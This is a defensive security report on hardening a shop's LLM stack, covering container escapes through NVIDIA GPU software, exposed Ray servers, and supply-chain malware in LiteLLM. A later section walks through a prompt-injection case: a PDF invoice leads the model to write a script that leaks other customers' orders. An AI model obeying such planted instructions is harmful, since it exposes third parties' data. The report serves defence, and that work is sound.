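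Signatures helped least in the October attack on LiteLLM, where the project had used them most carefully. A signature shows that a particular process produced a file, but the attacker controlled that process, so a signature check would have passed. The build record, however, named the source repository as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm. Tools that compared the recorded source with the expected name would have rejected the image. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with short-lived ones, which removes a key that somebody could steal, but an attacker who controls the release process could still use it to sign a file.

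The same limit applies to signed models. OWASP recommends asking suppliers to sign model files, but says there is no agreed standard for this yet. That is out of date, since the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. Even so, the people behind the fake privacy filter could have signed their repository, and the signature would have helped only operators who noticed that the signer wasn't OpenAI.

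Pinning has the best record in these cases, and CIS asks for it in item 5.28. Operators who instead pulled the `latest` tag during those 2 hours and 34 minutes in October got the malware. On Kubernetes, the AlwaysPullImages plugin that CIS recommends can make this worse. It makes the machine check the registry each time it starts a container, so a pod using the `main-stable` tag gets whatever image the tag points to at that moment. Operators can keep the plugin and avoid the problem by referring to images by digest, as the shop's corrected command does.

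Pinning doesn't protect people who upgrade while a malicious version is online. PyPI therefore recommends a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores packages newer than, for example, three days. Both malicious packages were online for less than three hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. The CIS Docker Benchmark doesn't recommend such a wait, and its recommendation to rebuild images with security patches encourages operators to upgrade sooner. PyPI suggests letting urgent security fixes skip the wait, as the update tools Dependabot and Renovate do by default.

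In the shop, LiteLLM would run in the gateway, the container with the database password and a connection to the internet. A read-only file system wouldn't help because the malware was already part of the package. Running as an ordinary user wouldn't help either, since any process can read its own environment variables. An allowlist for outgoing traffic could have blocked the theft, but the October malware sent the stolen data to a domain that used LiteLLM's name, and a hurried engineer might well have approved that domain.

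The CIS guidance would have helped against the March malware's attempt to spread. If the cluster had withheld Kubernetes credentials from pods that didn't need them and had refused privileged pods, the malware could not have placed a privileged pod on every machine. It would still have taken whatever secrets were in the first container.

### Servers that take commands from strangers

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python work, including model training and serving, over many machines. vLLM can use it when a model is too big for one machine, so the shop could end up running Ray if it outgrew its single GPU. Programs submit work through Ray's job interface, which has no login and by design runs whatever command it receives. Ray's maintainers say that it belongs only in a "strictly-controlled network environment", so they dispute that the missing login is a flaw. Security databases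 still list it as one, CVE-2023-48022.

Many operators ignored that condition. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when their company, Oligo Security, described the first attacks in March 2024. The count includes decoys that researchers set up, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from a high count, but the attack itself is well documented.

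The attackers sent every server they could find a job that told it to contact an address they controlled. They knew a server was open if it made contact. A second job got a list of all machines in the cluster from Ray and started the attackers' script on each one. They needed no further flaw to spread, because Ray's scheduler is designed to start programs on other machines. On one cluster they kept a remote command line open for 22 hours.

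The attackers mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency. They favoured clusters with Nvidia's A100 GPUs, killed rival miners, and disguised their own program with names that looked like parts of Linux. Infected machines downloaded the latest version of the script every 15 minutes. The attackers also took cloud tokens, source code, datasets and proprietary models, according to Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure*. GitLab closed their account on 5 November 2025, and five days later they were working from GitHub.

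Langflow is a visual tool for building AI applications. Versions before 1.3.0 had a web address that checked whether Python code was valid, and anyone could use it without logging in. The check ran the function definitions in the code. Python evaluates a function's default values when it defines the function, so an attacker could hide a command in a default value and the server would run it, even if nobody called the function.

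Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* reports that, after exploiting the flaw, attackers printed the server's environment variables, which often contain passwords, and checked which Linux capabilities they had. They then downloaded Flodrix, malware that uses the infected machine to help flood other sites with traffic. Trend Micro does not give the number of victims. In the case it examined, the malware started with an invalid setting and deleted itself, possibly because the attackers were still working out which servers were worth keeping.

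CSA Singapore's alert *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and dates the fix to March 2025. The US cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 5 May. An operator who followed CIS's advice to scan images and rebuild them with patches would have had the fix before then. The fix requires users to log in, but anyone with an account can still run code on the server.

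Patching couldn't do the same for Ray, because Lumelsky and Elbaz couldn't point to a fixed version. Even if a scanner reported the flaw and an operator rebuilt the image the same day, the server would be just as exposed. Ray 2.52, released in late 2025, added an optional login token.

### Could a compliant cluster have been taken over?

Suppose a company runs Ray on Kubernetes and meets every CIS recommendation at both levels. The Ray pods run as an ordinary user with no capabilities, the default seccomp filter is on, and each namespace has a network policy. An engineer who wants to watch training jobs from home then opens Ray's dashboard to the internet. This also exposes the interface for submitting jobs, because both use the same port.

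CIS requires the Kubernetes API server and the kubelet to reject anonymous requests, but the attackers' request bypasses both and goes straight to Ray. Ray's job interface can similarly start programs on other machines, but the benchmark doesn't cover it because it is part of an application. The network policy recommendation doesn't necessarily help, because a policy that allows incoming traffic to the dashboard still satisfies it. The attack can also spread without breaking Kubernetes' permissions, since Ray's machines must be able to communicate with each other for Ray to work.

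Attackers could have taken over the Ray cluster and its GPUs even if the cluster had followed every CIS recommendation. The CIS rules for Docker have the same gap. Item 5.14 requires operators to bind each open port to one chosen address, and the audit passes even if that address is public. Item 5.9, which covers opening only needed ports, would catch the mistake if the auditor asked whether the dashboard had to be public, so CIS leaves that check to a person.

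Compliance would have hindered the attackers. Without root and with a read-only file system, they could not have installed scheduled tasks or system services in the container, and without extra capabilities they could not have changed firewall rules to lock out rivals. But Ray needs a writable temporary directory, which a miner can run from, and the attackers could restart the miner through the same open interface whenever a pod restarted.

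OWASP's default-deny rule for network traffic, from the AISVS draft, would have done more. The miners connected to their pool over port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic, so a firewall that allows all traffic on that port lets them through. A rule that allows only listed destinations blocks the pool, the GitLab address from which the attackers fetched their script, and the download of Flodrix. OWASP is less direct about the missing login. AISVS excludes requirements already covered by OWASP's general standard for web applications, and one of the oldest of these is to require a login for powerful functions. A team that tests its AI systems against AISVS alone can miss a missing login.

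The practical rule for the shop is to keep every AI server on an internal network and let engineers reach dashboards through a gateway that checks who they are. The corrected setup already lets only the shop's gateway connect to the inference server, vLLM, which accepts requests without a password unless an operator sets one.

### Stolen GPU time and stolen tokens

An A100 costs $3 to $4 an hour to rent, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz. An attacker who mines on eight of them for 30 days uses 5,760 GPU hours, which cost the owner about $17,000 to $23,000.

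The limits that CIS recommends don't measure GPU use. The memory and process limits cover only host memory and the number of processes, and the processor setting in item 5.12 only sets containers' priority when the machine is busy. Kubernetes assigns GPUs to pods as whole devices. It can limit how many a team holds at once, but not how many hours they run or for what purpose. A cryptocurrency miner in a container that legitimately has a GPU can therefore run around the clock without exceeding any of these limits.

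The ShadowRay attackers also hid their activity from monitoring. They kept processor use at about 60 per cent, and on one cluster Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while the miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory, because the miner ran as a separate process that Ray didn't count. Operators should take GPU readings from the driver on the host and compare them with the expected workload. For example, somebody should investigate if the shop's GPU is busy at four in the morning while the gateway has no open chats.

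OWASP covers this harm under unbounded consumption, but the request quota it recommends doesn't limit a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the GPU without sending requests to the model.

Thieves can also steal computing power without entering a GPU container. After the October attack on LiteLLM, Wiz saw the attackers test whether stolen Amazon credentials gave access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for using commercial models, about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems. In this kind of theft, which security researchers call LLMjacking, the thief uses the models and the owner of the credentials pays. The computation happens in Amazon's data centres, so neither the settings on the victim's containers nor a quota at the victim's gateway can limit it.

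The shop has to limit the credential itself. It could give its gateway a key that works for only one model, expires quickly and has a spending limit at the provider. If the shop rents its host, it should also block containers from the cloud metadata service, as the AISVS draft requires. Some of the Amazon credentials that the attackers tested came from Kubernetes machines.

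## Do the rules prevent escape through GPU software?

An attacker who gets code running in the shop's inference server may next try to reach the host, and from there the gateway and its database password. The attacker could escape the container through the NVIDIA toolkit that attaches the GPU or the NVIDIA driver that operates it. Most CIS settings would have done little against the known flaws in either, because those settings restrict the application inside the container, while the toolkit and driver work outside it. Updating promptly and controlling which images run would have helped much more.

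### How a container gets its GPU

The driver libraries in a GPU container have to match the driver in the host's kernel, because NVIDIA can change how the two communicate in any release. An image can't contain the right libraries for every host, so the host supplies them when the container starts.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU. Wiz, whose researchers found several of the toolkit's flaws, describes the sequence for Docker. Docker passes the operator's request to runc, the program that creates the container. On the way, the toolkit adds a hook, an extra program that runc must call during start-up, to the container's definition. Runc sets up the namespaces and control groups, then calls the hook. The hook adds the GPU's device files, the driver libraries and some NVIDIA tools to the container's file tree. Runc then applies the remaining restrictions and starts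 the application.

The hook runs on the host with root privileges and handles files from the image before the container's main security controls take effect. If an attacker built the image, the hook is processing the attacker's files.

A newer method, the Container Device Interface (CDI), avoids much of this code. NVIDIA's software lists the host's device files and libraries in advance, and the container runtime itself adds them to the container.

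Once the application is running, it sends its commands straight to the driver. Ordinary users can send most of these commands, according to the security company Quarkslab. An attacker therefore needs only to run code in a container with a GPU to exploit a flaw in the driver, but usually needs to control an image to exploit one in the toolkit.

### Five flaws in the toolkit

| Flaw | Published | Last affected toolkit | Severity (of 10) | What an attacker could do |
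|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 26 September 2024 | 1.16.1 | 8.3 (first 9.0) | Reach the host's file system |
| CVE-2024-0135 | January 2025 | 1.17.2 | 7.6 | Modify a program on the host |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 12 February 2025 | 1.17.3 | 8.3 | Reach the host's file system |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 1.17.7 | 9.0 | Run code with elevated privileges |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 1 July 2026 | 1.19.0 | 8.5 | Run code and gain privileges |

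Wiz reported the first flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia Container Toolkit found to have worrying security flaws*. It is a "time of check to time of use" flaw, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that a crafted image could access the host's file system under the toolkit's default settings. Hosts that used CDI were not affected. The access was read-only, but Wiz still gained full control of the host through Docker's socket.

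The flaw mattered most to cloud companies that run customers' images on shared machines. In the conference talk *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, two of the Wiz researchers, Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025), demonstrated escapes at the AI hosting service Replicate and the cloud provider DigitalOcean. Wiz found that at some providers, an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster that several customers shared.

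CERT-EU (2024), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, advised upgrading to toolkit 1.16.2 and GPU Operator 24.6.2. Operators who did so were still vulnerable. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* describes how the September update left a way to escape. NVIDIA published the remaining flaw as CVE-2025-23359, 139 days after the first flaw, with a fix in version 1.17.4. Wiz withheld its technical details until then.

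According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), which reproduces NVIDIA's records, the second fix stopped the toolkit from adding certain compatibility libraries from the image to the container's standard library folder by default. A setting named `allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container` restores the old behaviour for applications that need it, but also brings back the flaw. An auditor should therefore check that setting as well as the version number.

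Between those two fixes came CVE-2024-0135, which could let a crafted image modify a program on the host, according to Wiz's *CVE-2024-0135*.

Wiz reported the fourth flaw at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, in May 2025. The toolkit didn't restrict environment variables before it started a hook, according to *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) by the Zero Day Initiative, which organises the contest. An image can set environment variables, so a malicious image could influence a privileged process on the host and run its own code there. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw.

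The sources differ on which GPU Operator releases have this flaw. NVIDIA's record in GCVE (2025) lists releases up to 25.3.0, whereas Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* also includes 25.3.1. Administrators can settle the question by checking which toolkit version the Operator installed.

NVIDIA scored the flaw 9.0, which counts as critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* uses the lower rating "Important", because an attacker first needs a foothold in a container on the machine. Both ratings are reasonable for different operators. A cloud service that runs its customers' images gives every customer that foothold. The shop runs only vLLM's official image, so an attacker would have to tamper with that image first. Wiz advises operators to first patch the hosts that run untrusted or public images, regardless of internet exposure.

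In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed another time-of-check flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) reports that it affects the toolkit and GPU Operator releases up to 26.3.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists toolkit 1.19.1 as the fixed version and offers no workaround.

There is little sign that criminals have used these flaws. The US cybersecurity agency's assessments in the GCVE records list no exploitation of CVE-2025-23266 as of July 2025, and only a demonstration for CVE-2025-23359 as of April 2025. In autumn 2026, a statistical forecast in the same records put the chance that somebody would exploit each flaw within 30 days at between 3 and 4 per cent, which is higher than for almost nine in ten known flaws. Attackers who can send jobs to an open Ray server have less need to escape a container.

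### Flaws in the driver

The driver is the greater worry for the shop, because an attacker who has broken into vLLM can already send commands to the driver. Bastide (2025), writing for Quarkslab, describes two bugs in NVIDIA's open-source Linux kernel modules that let an ordinary process read and write kernel memory, which amounts to control of the host. NVIDIA fixed both in its October 2025 driver update.

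In 2026, researchers found another route to the driver. Three attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, use Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. They use it on a GPU's own memory to corrupt its page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use. The attacker's program can then read and write all of the GPU's memory. GPUBreach then takes over the host by exploiting bugs in the NVIDIA driver, as The Hacker News (2026) reports.

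The GeForge Rowhammer attack flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX 6000, a workstation card, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). On the RTX 3060, the attack gave root command-line access to the host. Both cards use GDDR6 memory, while large data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use a different type, so the results don't show that the same attacks work on those GPUs.

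A common defence against hostile devices is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, according to ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026). The IOMMU doesn't stop it because the final step attacks the driver, which has to accept data from the GPU. Error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, makes such attacks harder, but neither CIS container benchmark checks whether it is on.

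### What the CIS settings would have changed

The table covers the flaws with enough published detail to judge. Its entries are inferences from how each flaw works, not test results.

| CIS Docker setting | CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359 | CVE-2025-23266 | Driver bugs of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User other than root (4.1) | Limits the damage | No difference | No difference |
| Dropped capabilities (5.4) | Little difference | No difference | No difference |
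| Default seccomp filter (5.22) | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| User namespaces (2.10) | Limits the damage | Probably limits the damage | No difference |
| Trusted and pinned images (4.2, 5.28) | Stops it, unless the source is compromised | Stops it, unless the source is compromised | No difference |
| Updates | Stops it from toolkit 1.17.4 | Stops it from toolkit 1.17.8 | Stops it |

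*User other than root.* The first two flaws make the host's files appear inside the container, where ordinary file permissions determine what the application can do with them. By default, root in the container can open Docker's socket and nearly every file. An ordinary user can read only the files that the host lets everybody read, which normally excludes private keys. The attacker writes the image and is unlikely to name a harmless user in it, so the operator has to set the user at start-up. The shop does this with `--user 2000:0`, although that option leaves the server in root's group. In CVE-2025-23266 the attacker's code runs inside the hook, so the user chosen for the application has no effect on it.

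Dropping capabilities barely changes what an attacker can read through the first two flaws, because a root process without them still owns root's files. The seccomp filter doesn't stop those flaws because it takes effect only after the hook has finished. It doesn't stop the driver bugs either, because it has to allow ioctl calls for the GPU to work.

User namespaces limit the first two flaws in the same way as item 4.1 does. In CVE-2025-23266, runc starts the affected type of hook inside the container's own namespaces, so a user namespace should also remove the hook's root privileges on the host. But the GPU Operator doesn't support pods with their own user namespace, and CIS asks for the setting only at Level 2.

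*Updates.* CIS recommends keeping Docker up to date and rebuilding images with security patches, but no recommendation in its Docker Benchmark names the NVIDIA toolkit or driver. A host can therefore pass both checks with a vulnerable toolkit. Image scanners miss the toolkit because it is installed on the host. On Ubuntu, automatic security updates usually skip it because it comes from NVIDIA's package repository. The shop should add that repository to its update process and check the installed version with `nvidia-ctk --version`.

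CDI would have done more than any of the runtime settings. The first two flaws didn't affect it at all, and CVE-2025-23266 affected it only in toolkit versions before 1.17.5. Red Hat's AI edition of Linux escaped that flaw for this reason. CIS has no recommendation on how a GPU reaches a container. In Docker, the shop can generate the list and then request the GPU by its CDI name:

```
sudo nvidia-ctk cdi generate --output=/etc/cdi/nvidia.yaml

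docker run --device nvidia.com/gpu=0 ...
```

The second line replaces `--gpus device=0` in the shop's corrected command. Some versions of Docker need CDI turned on in the daemon's settings first, and the administrator has to make sure the list is up to date after each driver upgrade.

### Shared GPUs and leftover data

Attackers can also steal data from a GPU without escaping from a container. GPU programs keep intermediate results in a small, fast area called local memory. Many systems don't clear it before the next program starts, so that program can read what is left there. A talk at SCALE, a Linux conference in California, reported that 181 megabytes leaked per question to a language model, enough for an attacker to reconstruct the answer.

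The figure matches LeftoverLocals, a flaw that the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024 in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Trail of Bits didn't find it in NVIDIA's GPUs. The flaw is therefore weak evidence of the risk on the shop's GPU, but it shows that operators can't assume the hardware clears memory for them. The SCALE speaker advised clearing GPU memory automatically between workloads, partitioning the hardware, and not sharing a GPU between different types of workload.

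NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available mainly on its data-centre cards, partitions the hardware. An administrator can split an H100 into as many as seven partitions, each with its own computing units and share of the memory and cache. A program in one partition can't address another's memory. Time-slicing is more common, and it has containers take turns on the whole, undivided chip.

MIG doesn't prevent container escapes. All partitions depend on the same driver in the host kernel, so an attacker who exploits that driver from any partition can take over the host and access every other partition's data. The partitions also share some hardware, such as the connection to the host, so one workload might learn something about another by measuring how busy that connection is.

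The AISVS draft accepts either MIG or virtual machines for isolating GPU memory (4.7.5) and calls for blocking direct access from one GPU to another's memory. Control 4.7.8, which has no CIS equivalent, covers monitoring accelerators for signs that a workload is indirectly spying on others.

MIG would do little for the shop. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, the largest partition smaller than the whole chip has 40, and the shop's model needs 60 for its weights alone. All customers' chats also pass through one vLLM process, so a partition around that process wouldn't separate one customer from another. MIG suits a company that runs several small models for different teams.

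### gVisor's driver proxy

gVisor is a sandbox from Google that handles most of an application's system calls itself, in a separate process, so that few reach the host's kernel. GPU commands have to reach the real driver eventually, so gVisor adds a proxy named nvproxy. It receives the application's ioctl call, copies the parameters, and makes the matching call to the driver on the host.

The proxy forwards only calls on its list. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, the proxy exposes device files for control, for memory management, and for each GPU. It blocks driver functions that common GPU programs didn't need in the developers' tests, and by default it also excludes the driver's graphics and video features. An attacker can't reach a bug in a blocked function, but gVisor's developers acknowledge that the proxy is much less effective against bugs in the functions it forwards.

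gVisor didn't fully protect against the toolkit either. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 could bring host files into a gVisor sandbox, although the last step of its attack, through Docker's socket, did not work unchanged on some Linux distributions. With NVIDIA's runtime, gVisor supports only the older "legacy" way of attaching GPUs, which is the one that the flaws of 2024 and early 2025 affected. A team that adopts gVisor this way gives up the protection of CDI and depends more on toolkit updates.

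gVisor also accepts only the driver versions on its list, which follows the versions that Google offers on its own Kubernetes service. When NVIDIA releases an urgent fix, an operator may have to wait until gVisor supports it. MIG's control files are unsupported, and so are some Kubernetes clusters outside Google's service.

gVisor remains useful against the rest of the kernel. According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities had appeared in 2026 by October. That count overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a number to almost any bug that might affect security. But one of those flaws is enough for an escape from an ordinary container, and an inference server contains a great deal of third-party code through which an attacker could get in.

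gVisor's developers describe its overhead as negligible but give no measurements. Their reasoning is plausible, since the proxy does little more than pass commands on and the GPU does the heavy work. Loading the model is a likelier problem. gVisor warns that downloading large models can crash the application unless the administrator raises a limit on the host. The shop would have to time its own model, both at start-up and while answering.

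### Virtual machines with their own GPU

In GPU passthrough, the host detaches the GPU from its own NVIDIA driver and gives the whole device to a virtual machine, which loads a driver into its own kernel. An attacker who exploits a driver bug then controls the virtual machine's kernel, but still has to break the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. This also applies to the final step of GPUBreach, because the driver it attacks is no longer in the host's kernel.

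Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier of this kind wherever different customers share a system, and advises against relying on containers alone. Kata Containers, an open-source runtime, makes this practical on Kubernetes by starting each pod in a small virtual machine. In Red Hat's version for OpenShift, one NVIDIA component prepares the GPUs for passthrough and another advertises them to the cluster. Administrators have to configure all the GPUs on a machine for the same type of pod, so a company with one GPU machine can't run ordinary GPU containers and virtual-machine pods on it at the same time.

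Passthrough also gives the virtual machine control of a physical card, which another customer may use next. NVIDIA advises cloud operators to wipe memory, check the firmware of every device and erase local drives before they reassign a machine. It considers dedicated physical machines the best isolation but also the most expensive, and expects virtual machines to meet most needs.

*Confidential computing* protects a workload from its host, for customers who don't trust the host's owner. Recent AMD and Intel processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the host can't read it. Since the H100, some NVIDIA GPUs can join this protected area. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU produces evidence that its hardware is genuine and its firmware is unmodified. A separate service checks this evidence before releasing secrets, such as the key to an encrypted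 image. The AISVS draft has controls for encrypting memory, checking this kind of evidence, and keeping model weights sealed while a model runs.

This wouldn't help the shop against someone who breaks into vLLM, because the attacker's code would run inside the protected area. It would help if the shop rented its GPU from another company and didn't want that company to have access to customers' messages. In Red Hat's version, a confidential pod can have only one GPU, which would be enough for the shop's model but not for much larger ones. Red Hat has tested the feature on NVIDIA's H100 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs.

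Red Hat says the encryption keeps up with the full speed of the link between processor and GPU, but it doesn't publish timings for a model. Any slowdown should occur mostly while the server loads its 60 gigabytes of weights, since very little data crosses that link for each word of an answer.

The shop uses Docker on one host, so it doesn't need Kata. It could avoid moving the gateway to a second machine by running the gateway in one virtual machine and the inference server, toolkit and driver in another that has the GPU. A flaw in the toolkit or driver would then expose only the public model and the chats that vLLM is processing.

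## Do the rules contain an agent that runs model-written code?

An attacker needs a flaw or somebody's mistake to run code in the shop's inference server, but not in the Python container, which runs whatever the model writes. CIS settings restrict what that code can do to the host and to other containers. They do much less about code that stays inside its container and misuses the access the shop gave it.

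### One invoice, step by step

So far the gateway has looked up orders itself and passed the results to the model. Suppose customers start asking about purchases from earlier years, so the engineers let scripts query the shop's order service directly. They give the Python container a network connection and a read-only key to the service. The key works for every customer's orders, because one container serves every customer. They also harden the container:

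```
docker network create shop-scripts

docker run --detach --name python-runner \
  --network shop-scripts \
  --env ORDER_KEY \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:noexec,nosuid,size=64m \
  --memory 256m --cpu-shares 512 --pids-limit 100 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --health-cmd "python -c pass" \
  shop/python-runner@sha256:<digest>
```

This container passes item 4.1 and every applicable runtime recommendation in version 1.8.0 of the CIS Docker Benchmark. Docker's default seccomp filter and AppArmor profile stay on because none of the container's options turn them off.

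Now suppose a customer uploads a PDF invoice containing an instruction for the model to collect other customers' orders and send them to a web address. The customer may not know the instruction is there, since someone else could have written the file.

| Step | CIS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway adds the invoice's text to the model's input | None | Prompt injection; goal hijack (ASI01) |
| The model writes a script that calculates the refund and also obeys the invoice | None | Improper output handling; ASI05, check code before it runs |
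| The container runs the script | Docker 4.1, 5.4, 5.11, 5.13, 5.22, 5.26, 5.29 and others all pass | ASI05, a sandbox with strict limits |
| The script reads the key and requests other customers' orders | Docker: none. Kubernetes, Level 2: keep the key in a file | Excessive agency; privilege abuse (ASI03) |
| The script sends the orders to the outside address | Docker: none. Kubernetes 5.3.2, Level 2: a policy on incoming traffic is enough to pass | ASI05, limits on network access; AISVS draft 4.3.1, default-deny rules |
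| The script returns the correct refund, and the customer sees an ordinary answer | None | ASI05, log what the model generates and runs |

The CIS settings on the list don't stop the script, because each one blocks something the script doesn't need. The script runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities, uses one process and a few megabytes of memory, and writes nothing to disk. It reads a key that the engineers made available to scripts and opens the same kind of web connection as a legitimate order lookup. Moving the key to a file wouldn't help, since scripts would need to read the file too. The Level 2 item on user namespaces wouldn't help either, because the script never tries to act as root.

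This kind of theft has happened to real products, though not necessarily through generated code. For ASI01, Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data without any visible sign.

### Five controls and who asks for them

No method reliably prevents the model from following instructions in the invoice, so the shop has to limit what the script can reach and send out. NVIDIA and Anthropic have published advice on this. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from its AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, and mainly concerns coding agents on developers' machines. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* is for companies that run agents built on its Claude models.

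| Control | OWASP | NVIDIA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist for outgoing traffic | ASI05; AISVS draft 4.3.1; AI Exchange | Mandatory | No network, plus a proxy with an allowlist |
| Credentials outside the sandbox | AI Exchange; ASI03 covers the risk | Recommends giving the sandbox only what a task needs | Recommended, with a proxy that adds them |
| Short-lived containers | ASI05; AI Exchange | Recommended | Suggests folders that vanish when the container stops |
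| Limits per tool | AISVS draft 9.3.2 | Not covered | Limits for the whole container |
| Approval for risky actions | ASI05; AISVS 1.0, in the chapter on agents | Recommended, with a new approval every time | Rules that allow an action, block it or ask first |

Most of these ideas appear in *V6. Agents and Plugins*, an OWASP draft that predates AISVS. It has consecutive items on outgoing traffic, narrowly scoped tokens, manual approval and short-lived sandboxes.

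### Closing the way out

NVIDIA's other two mandatory controls stop an agent from writing outside its working folder and from changing its own configuration files. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but doesn't require one. So for an agent that reads untrusted text, NVIDIA's engineers worry more about an open network connection than about a container escape, because an attacker with an open connection can steal data or take remote control without exploiting anything further.

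Anthropic's example of a hardened Docker command has most of the same options as the shop's, plus `--network none`, which removes every outside network connection. The container can reach the outside only through a socket file that leads to a proxy on the host. The proxy forwards requests to approved addresses and can log them. Programs that ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, as Node.js does by default with its `fetch` function, fail to connect.

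A CIS audit would record failures for Anthropic's container and none for the shop's, even though only Anthropic's blocks the theft. Anthropic caps processor use with `--cpus`, but CIS's audit command for item 5.12 checks a different setting, the processor share, and would find it unset. Anthropic's example also names an image without a version (5.28) and sets no health check (5.27).

The shop can get a similar result by recreating its script network without a route to the internet, and attaching a proxy that has one. A check for this is as easy to write as most CIS audits:

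```
docker network create --internal shop-scripts
docker network inspect --format '{{ .Internal }}' shop-scripts
```

The second command prints `true`. An auditor has to repeat it for every network the container is on. `--network none` is stricter, because a container on an internal network can sometimes still reach services on the host. LatticeFlow AI, a vendor of AI evaluations, offers an automated check that a hosted Claude agent can contact only approved destinations, so CIS could add a similar one.

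Allowlists also have gaps. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on running agents in small virtual machines, describes filtering by domain name as the common method. But a simple proxy can check only the name the program gives it, because the rest of the traffic is encrypted. Anthropic warns that a program can sometimes give an approved name and reach a different site. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can catch this, though the operator must install the proxy's certificate in the container. NVIDIA also advises operators to restrict domain name lookups to trusted servers, because a program can hide stolen data in the lookups.

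An agent can also send data to any address on the list. The shop's list would have one entry, the order service, and the key for that service is read-only, so a script could leave little data there.

Data can still leak through the chat. If the attacker is the customer, the script can return other people's orders as its result, and the model will include them in its answer. Network restrictions don't stop this because the answer is allowed traffic. Checking that the result is a possible refund amount would block most of these leaks. That check doesn't work for questions about past purchases, where the right answer is text, so the shop also has to limit which orders a script can read.

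### Keeping the key outside

Anthropic recommends that the container hold no key. A script sends its request without one to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards the request, so the script has no key to steal. NVIDIA instead advises starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs, ideally through a broker that issues short-lived tokens. AISVS requirement C9.4.3, on rotating agents' credentials, would limit how long a thief could use a stolen key, but this script needs only a few seconds to use it.

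A script can still use a key that is hidden from it. If the proxy adds the same all-customer key to every request, the script can retrieve anybody's orders. So the gateway has to send the proxy the customer's identity for each conversation, and the proxy has to reject requests for anyone else's orders. The OWASP draft gives a similar example, in which an agent that reads one Slack channel should have a token for that channel only.

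This restriction would limit the damage from the invoice more than any other control here, because even with an open internet connection, the script could send out only the orders of the customer who uploaded the file.

A proxy has a harder time adding a key to an encrypted request, because it would have to decrypt the request first. Anthropic's alternative is a custom tool, a small service outside the sandbox that accepts a request without a key and makes the authenticated one itself. For the shop, that could be a function in the gateway that returns the current customer's orders, which is nearly what the shop had before its engineers gave scripts a key.

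A proxy also keeps the credentials in one place. Anthropic considers this an advantage because there is only one store to protect, but it also makes the proxy worth attacking. LiteLLM, one of the four proxies Anthropic lists as options, had malware in its official releases twice in 2026. The CIS rules on pinned images, non-root users and dropped capabilities are useful here because the proxy is a conventional program that should never run unknown code.

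Keeping credentials out of an agent's reach guards against attackers and also against mistakes by its model, which Anthropic warns can cause the agent to take unintended actions.

### Short lives, small tools and human approval

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on securing agents in Kubernetes, recommends a new sandbox for every session, because one that persists can carry data from one user to the next. NVIDIA also accepts rebuilding a virtual machine on a schedule, for example weekly. Scheduled rebuilds may be reasonable for a developer working alone, but the shop's container runs scripts for hundreds of strangers a week.

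Even so, a fresh container wouldn't stop the invoice attack, which is over in seconds.

A gateway that starts these containers through Docker's socket gains control of the host and breaks CIS item 5.32. A safer design is a small service on the host that accepts a script and always starts the same image with the same options. On Kubernetes, the Agent Sandbox project provides isolated environments for generated code on request, and starts some in advance so that users don't have to wait.

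CIS's memory and process limits apply to a whole container, while the AISVS draft also includes limits on each tool's disk use, outgoing traffic and running time. Neither CIS container benchmark limits how long a container may run, so the service that starts the script has to stop it, for example after ten seconds. The proxy could also cap order lookups at 20 per conversation, so that a script would get 20 orders instead of 50,000 even if the check on customers failed.

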